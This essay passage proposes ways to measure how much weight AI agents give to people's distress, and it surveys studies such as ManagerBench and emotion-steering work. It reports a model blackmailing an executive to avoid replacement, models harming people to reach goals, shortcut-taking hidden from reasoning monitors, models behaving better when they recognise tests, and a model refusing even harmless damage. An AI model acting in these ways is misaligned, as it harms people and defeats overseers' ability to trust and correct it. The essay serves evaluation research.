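To measure weight, testers can vary the gain and the distress until the agent has no preference between a harmful option and a harmless one. Suppose frightening a customer causes 7 more distress than explaining the policy. The program explains when frightening her would earn it 2 more, frightens her when that would earn it 4 more, and does each half the time when the difference is 3. At that point the extra gain exactly balances the weighted distress:

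$$3 = w \times 7, \quad \text{so} \quad w = \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

However, a program with a fixed penalty of 3 for anything it classes as harmful would also be indifferent at that point. To tell the two apart, testers need to repeat the measurement with a more severe harm, and fit

$$\text{extra gain needed} = a + w \times \text{extra distress}$$

where $a$ is the fixed penalty.

| Program | Extra gain needed for 7 more distress | Extra gain needed for 14 more distress | $a$ | $w$ |
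|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs distress | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3/7 |
| Follows a rule | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Does both | 5 | 8 | 2 | 3/7 |
| Does neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the program responds the same way however severe the predicted distress is, it gives the amount of distress no weight, even if its rule makes it behave well most of the time. A rule can be a good safeguard, but this one would treat annoying a customer the same as driving her to despair.

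Testers have to use the program's own prediction of distress in this calculation. If they assume 7 but the program predicts only 3.5, it will be indifferent at an extra gain of 1.5, and they will calculate its weight as 0.21 instead of 0.43. They would make the same mistake if the program predicted the distress correctly but assigned a 50% probability to the customer being fictional.

Replaying the decision makes the estimate fairly precise. Suppose that near the indifference point, each extra unit of gain makes the program 25 percentage points more likely to frighten the customer. With a hundred replays, we could then estimate that point to within about 0.4 units of gain, and $w$ to within about 0.06. A program can start each replay with no memory of the earlier ones, whereas a person would remember their previous answers.

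*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) estimated how much weight people and language-model agents gave to a partner's outcome when they made decisions in pairs. The average weight was 0.34 for 764 people and 0.21 for 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B. The agents had been given different personalities, and their average weight was 0.31 when two risk-takers worked together but zero when a risk-taker worked with a neutral partner. The same model's weight can evidently change with the personality it is given and the partner it has. The individual estimates also varied a lot, and giving weight to a partner's outcome is not the same as giving weight to the partner's distress.

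*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing test for harm to people. A language model plays a manager with a goal, such as a higher crop yield. It must choose between an option that reaches the goal but hurts people, for example by causing minor injuries to farm workers, and one that spares them but misses the goal. The researchers set the harm at 5 or 15 per cent and the benefit at 10 or 50 per cent. In parallel cases, the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. The researchers repeated the test with an added instruction to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters".

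| Model | Avoided harming people | Accepted damage to objects | Avoided harming people after the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 7 per cent | 98 per cent | 1 per cent |
| GPT-4o | 44 per cent | 97 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56 per cent | 85 per cent | 1 per cent |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 87 per cent | 44 per cent | 76 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96 per cent | 13 per cent | 90 per cent |

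Poor understanding of harm doesn't explain the low scores. Simhi and colleagues also asked the models to compare the options on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant that the goal-seeking option was much more harmful. Qwen-3 8B gave an average rating of 1.07, yet it avoided harming people in only 7 per cent of cases. It could hardly have missed the harm, which was part of the choice itself. But every model avoided harm more often when more people were affected, so even the worst model seems to have given people some weight, though usually far too little to outweigh its goal.

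Claude Sonnet 4 hurt people least often, but it avoided damaging furniture almost as consistently. A larger benefit also made little difference to its choices, so it may have been following a general rule against anything that sounded damaging. GPT-4o hurt people much more often, but it distinguished more sharply between people and objects.

These models are more than a year old. The test has only two levels of harm and two of benefit, so it can't locate an indifference point, the gain at which an agent would be equally willing to accept or refuse a given harm. Adding more levels would be easy. Testers would also need to include harms so slight that almost anyone would accept them for a large enough gain. If an agent refuses every harmful option, testers can only put a lower limit on the gain it would require.

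### Learning from distress and from losses

An agent may give distress proper weight when told how upset a customer will be, but still be slow to learn after it has upset one. No one seems to have compared how a language model learns from others' distress with how it learns from its own losses, but the experiments on human learning suggest a way to do it.

Suppose the program has two sales scripts, one earning 10 a call and the other 9, and at first neither upsets anyone. In one version of the test, the better-paid script's commission then drops by 3 a call. In the other, its commission stays the same, but each customer now ends the call with a distress of 7. If earlier tests have put $w$ at 3/7, the two changes are equally bad for the program, so it should abandon the script equally fast in both versions.

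With a learning rate of 0.2, the program's estimate for the script falls from 10 to 9.4 and then to 8.92, so it switches after two calls. If it learns from customers' distress at a rate of 0.05, it switches after eight calls, and if it gives distress no weight, it never switches.

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what upsets people, so the test should use a cause of distress that isn't in their training data. For example, the customers could come from an invented country where an ordinary phrase is a serious insult. In ordinary use, most language models learn only from the record of the current task, so the test would measure how they use that record, not how training changes them.

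If the program is slow to switch, testers can borrow from the planet game that Zeng and colleagues used and tell it which phrase causes the trouble. If it then stops using the phrase, it probably just hadn't worked out the cause. The game also sometimes let players spend 50 points on a shield that blocked an attack. Similarly, if the insurance program could pay for a follow-up call that calms the customer, the most it would pay would be another measure of how much weight it gives to distress.

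### When nobody will find out

A program that minds only detection can pass every test so far, as long as it expects someone to check its calls. Testers can estimate how much of its restraint comes from concern by repeating the weight test with different chances of detection. If $p$ is the chance of detection, then

$$\text{measured weight} = w + p \times s$$

where $w$ is now the weight that remains when nobody will find out, and $s$ is the extra weight from fear of sanction. Suppose the measured weight is 0.5 when detection is certain and 0.14 when its chance is 0.1. Lowering $p$ by 0.9 has then lowered the weight by 0.36, so $s = 0.4$ and $w = 0.1$. Four fifths of the program's apparent concern was fear of getting caught.

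*ManagerBench* describes the harm as hard to trace but does not compare this with harm that is easy to trace. Simhi and colleagues did find signs of a "fear of exposure" in some of the models' answers. OpenAI has also published examples of a model's written reasoning about detection. In one, the model was told not to write code. It considered whether anyone could tell, reasoned that "they will know because I'm executing code via functions", and decided to comply.

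The program has to believe what testers tell it about detection, which is difficult because the testers are in fact watching. If it assumes it is always watched, the measured weight it gives to distress will be the same at every stated value of $p$, and restraint due to the risk of detection will look like concern for customers. Testers could check for this with a trivial rule, such as the one against writing code. If the program breaks that rule more often when told that nobody will look, it probably believes them. If it still doesn't frighten more customers, something other than the risk of detection is restraining it.

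Testers should also vary what the customer can do in return. A program may treat her kindly because she might renew the policy next year, so in some versions of the test, testers should make clear to the program that it will never deal with her again.

### Changing the prediction inside the model

A language model turns what it reads into long lists of numbers, and some concepts correspond to a consistent pattern in those numbers, called a direction. Researchers can measure how strongly a direction is present with a "probe", or strengthen it while the model runs, which is called steering. In principle, steering allows a much more direct test of whether a program gives weight to the distress it predicts. Testers would find the direction for the customer's predicted distress, strengthen it, and see whether the program became less willing to frighten her.

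The formula also gives the expected size of the effect. If steering adds 2 to the distress a program predicts she will feel when frightened, a program with $w = 3/7$ should need about 0.86 more gain before it frightens her, and a program with $w = 0$ should need no more than before. Testers would also have to ask the program how upset she will be. If steering changes its answer but not its choice, the program gives the prediction no weight. If steering changes neither, the testers have probably steered something other than the prediction.

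This exact test is still a proposal, but researchers have tried parts of it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then extracted a direction for each emotion from the model's internal activity. To check that the directions reflected more than wording, they used messages that differed only in a number. When a user claimed to have taken a more dangerous dose of a painkiller, the "afraid" direction was more active and the "calm" direction was less active.

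The directions also affected the model's preferences. The researchers had it choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. This shows that an internal representation can influence a choice, but it doesn't show that predicted distress does, because bliss and hostility are not predictions of how a victim will feel.

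Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a test in which an early version of the model could blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. The model did so in 22 per cent of runs, and adding the "desperate" direction made blackmail more common. The same direction was active when the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret, so the model represented his desperation and still used the secret against him. The direction was also active when the model decided to blackmail him, so a probe for desperation can detect either the victim's state or that of the character the model is playing.

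A model's representation of the user's emotions can be partly separated from its representation of its own. Sofroniew and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.11) between the emotions active at the end of a user's message and those active just before the model's reply. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reports a "pain" direction in 25 models that responded when someone mistreated the model but not when the user was suffering. Directions for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern. Testers who used the pain direction to measure a customer's distress would therefore find little, even in a model that predicted that distress perfectly.

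Adding the pain direction to Qwen 2.5 models raised the rate at which they pressed harmful buttons, such as one that deleted a user's photos, from at most 5 per cent of trials to between 51 and 94 per cent. One model, with 32 billion parameters, still answered factual questions as accurately as before, so the steering had not simply broken it. But the steered models also deleted their own weights (the numbers that make up the model), which looks more like a general loss of harm avoidance than a loss of concern for users.

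Cadile's (2025) study of small models, *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, comes closer to testing weight. Cadile looked for a direction in the models' activations that corresponded to giving up a task to help someone in need. In three models, a probe distinguished helpful text from task-focused text almost perfectly, though the final test used only 15 pairs of texts. Steering worked less well, with success rates of 65.3 and 61.7 per cent in two of the models. The third responded to 94.4 per cent of attempts to make it more helpful, but produced gibberish or nothing when Cadile tried to make it less helpful.

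One steered answer illustrates prediction without weight. The model was collecting coins while someone nearby suffered harassment. When steered away from empathy, it noted the harassment and then wrote that "my priority remains task completion". But the texts used to find the steering direction came from models explicitly told to put either wellbeing or efficiency first. Cadile suspects that the direction measures a lack of focus on the task rather than the presence of empathy.

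A direction that works as a probe can fail to change behaviour when used for steering. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), small shifts along a probe's direction barely changed how the model Gemma 4 12B rated competitive and prosocial items, and large shifts left it unable to answer with a number. Another direction in the same model did change the ratings, within limits. So if steering doesn't change an agent's choice, that is weak evidence that the agent gives no weight to the distress it predicts, unless the same steering changes the prediction.

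Other work casts doubt on what the probes detect. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) averaged fixed numerical codes for the words in a story, without running a language model. A randomly chosen story about the right emotion still scored higher than one about another emotion 84 to 88 per cent of the time. The painkiller test and the steering results are better evidence, because word averages can't explain them. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that the emotion directions may represent typical situations instead of emotions. If a direction represents something like "an emergency", the program might respond to the emergency and still give no weight to the customer's feelings about it.

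Steering may also help testers distinguish an agent that gives weight to distress from one that follows a rule. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found distinct directions for moral questions about rules and moral questions about consequences, and adding either one shifted a Qwen model's answers. But rewording the question had about as large an effect, so the directions may reflect the question's wording rather than how the model decides. In *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), steering a representation of past moral conduct shifted the probability of a moral choice by up to 17.1 points, with little loss of general ability in most models. None of these studies has yet produced an estimate of $w$ that testers could compare with the estimate from an agent's choices.

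### Passing the test without caring

An agent's choices show how much weight it gives to others only when acting on concern requires it to give something up. Kind words are poor evidence because an agent can say them without giving anything up. The programme at Penetanguishene, for example, may have taught psychopathic men to sound more considerate without making them so. Cold or composed language is also poor evidence. When researchers added the "desperate" direction to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cheated more on programming tasks, sometimes with written reasoning that looked calm and methodical.

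An agent that recognises tests is harder to assess. Suppose a program frightens half of its real customers, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In testing, the company will see it frighten only 10 per cent of customers. Leaving out the runs in which the program mentions a test would correct this figure only if the program mentioned every test it recognised. It would be better to build the tests from records of real calls, and to check whether the program behaves differently when testers make the same situation look more or less artificial.

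Psychologists who rate people on the PCL-R have a similar problem, because a person can describe remorse fluently in an interview, so they check what the person says against his institutional file. A company can do the same with logs of what the program did at work, which can be far more complete than a prison file. But a new version of a program has no history of its own, and its predecessor's may not apply to it. A bad record also doesn't show why a program behaved badly. It may have frightened customers because it didn't understand the effect on them, or because it stood to earn a very large commission.

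Logs often include the model's written reasoning, which training can make less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

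Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 per cent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which the model mentioned 89, there were 126 at the end, of which it mentioned only 80. Anyone who relied on the model's reasoning would have seen a slight improvement while its behaviour got worse. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. But mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the change.

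A company could get the same result if it penalised its insurance program for writing about customers' fear. The program would appear to no longer consider their fear, even though it had only stopped mentioning it.

The written reasoning of language models may become less useful even without such mistakes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave some evidence that models could not easily shape their reasoning to fool a reader. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grew more capable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were already weakening. Cheng adds that Google's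 earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model. No one knew this when the model was released, because the test did not exist yet.

### Reading the results together

A good or bad result on any one of these tests can have more than one explanation, so testers need to look at the results together. The table is for cases where they have already measured what the agent expects to gain and how likely it thinks the victim is to be real.

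| Predictions when asked | Choices as severity and gain vary | What else changes the choices | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Little response to real severity | Correcting the predictions makes the agent more careful | It does not foresee the distress |
| Good | Little response to severity at first | A question about feelings makes it more careful | It does not use its predictions unprompted |
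| Good | Follow the gain and ignore severity | Neither questions nor a higher internal prediction of distress | It gives distress no weight |
| Good | The same extra gain is needed at every severity | A change in whether the act counts as forbidden | It follows a rule against harm |
| Good | More extra gain is needed for worse harm | A lower chance of detection makes it much less careful | It fears getting caught |
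| Good | More extra gain is needed for worse harm | A higher internal prediction of distress makes it more careful, and the chance of detection has no effect | It gives distress weight |
| Good | It refuses every harmful option, including trivial harm and damage to objects | Nothing the testers try | It is cautious in general, and its weight is unknown |
| Good | Careful in obvious tests and careless in realistic ones | Signs that someone is testing it | It recognises tests, so its good results show little |
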